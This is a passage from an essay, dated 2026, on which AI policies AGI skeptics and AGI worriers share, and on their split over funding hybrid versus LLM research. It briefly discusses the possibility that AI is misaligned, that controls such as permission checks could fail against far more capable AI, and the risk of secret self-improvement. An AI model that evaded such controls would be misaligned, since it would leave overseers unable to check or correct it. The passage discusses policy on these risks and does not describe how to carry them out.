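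### What both camps want, and where they part

By the end of 2026, people who think AGI is far off and people who expect it soon were asking for many of the same things. Marcus and Dario Amodei both want independent people to check AI models, and Zvi reports that Amodei's second essay on pacing AI lists five things legislation should include. Marcus has even argued for a pause, at least by implication. When Jensen Huang said that a company that can't control its products should be shut down, Marcus replied that if he meant it, Huang would call for an immediate pause until the companies had sorted out their agents.

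The Asterisk essay has the most careful list of shared policies, because its writers disagree so strongly about the future. They all agree that:

- nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned
- current AI must not have independent control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions
- companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and the law should protect whistleblowers
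- governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the companies are doing
- rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it

Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, which is close to Marcus's view of reliability. Kokotajlo's group thinks such faults will probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

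The agreement works partly because it covers only the next few years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that permission checks and similar controls will fail against AI far more capable than people, so somebody has to solve alignment first. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will provide much of the protection. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thinks the results would overturn any argument about what AI can't do. If that happened, the shared list would no longer be enough for Kokotajlo's group, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to admit that their framework had failed.

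Marcus also disagrees with many of his new allies about how to talk about the danger. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, from September 2026, he defended Jacob Coxon against personal attacks but said that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the real problems worse. A government may respond to warnings of extinction with a treaty on superintelligence, and to Marcus's warnings with product recalls.

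Their deepest practical disagreement is over what to build next. Marcus wants to move money from ever larger LLMs to hybrids. According to Infobae, he told an interviewer that companies had been wrapping their models in conventional programs since late 2023 but didn't want to admit it, partly out of pride and partly because they can raise more money with a simple story. If he is right, moving money to hybrids in this loose sense would change little, because companies already fund them. Funding work on the unsolved problem of teaching machines to build structured models of the world would be the real change.

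To someone who fears AGI, that may be the worst possible investment, because success would bring AGI closer. Forethought also warns that today's methods may be unusually safe. LLMs first learn from human writing and absorb a good deal about human values, which makes it easier to train them to act on those values. Giving such values to a system that had learned everything from scratch by trying to win strategy games would be much harder.

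Marcus is pleased that the Tufts hybrid used almost a hundred times less energy than the purely learned models. But if a hybrid AGI were as energy-efficient, many more groups could build one, which is part of what Byrnes fears.

Some people who worry about AGI don't want to keep LLMs, though. Zvi, discussing the risk of creating AI systems that deserve rights, suggested not building such systems and perhaps looking at other architectures. Marcus could reply that if somebody will find the missing ingredient anyway, it would be better if they were working on systems that people can read and check.

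A funder who can't tell which side is right could separate two kinds of hybrid research. Guards, proof checkers and better specifications make existing systems safer and do little to speed up the search for world models. Methods that learn world models from data could make AGI easier to inspect, but could also bring it sooner. Funding only the first kind would suit most people who fear AGI. But it would exclude the part of Marcus's programme that he considers most important and, if he is right, leave that work to groups that may care less about whether anyone can check the result.
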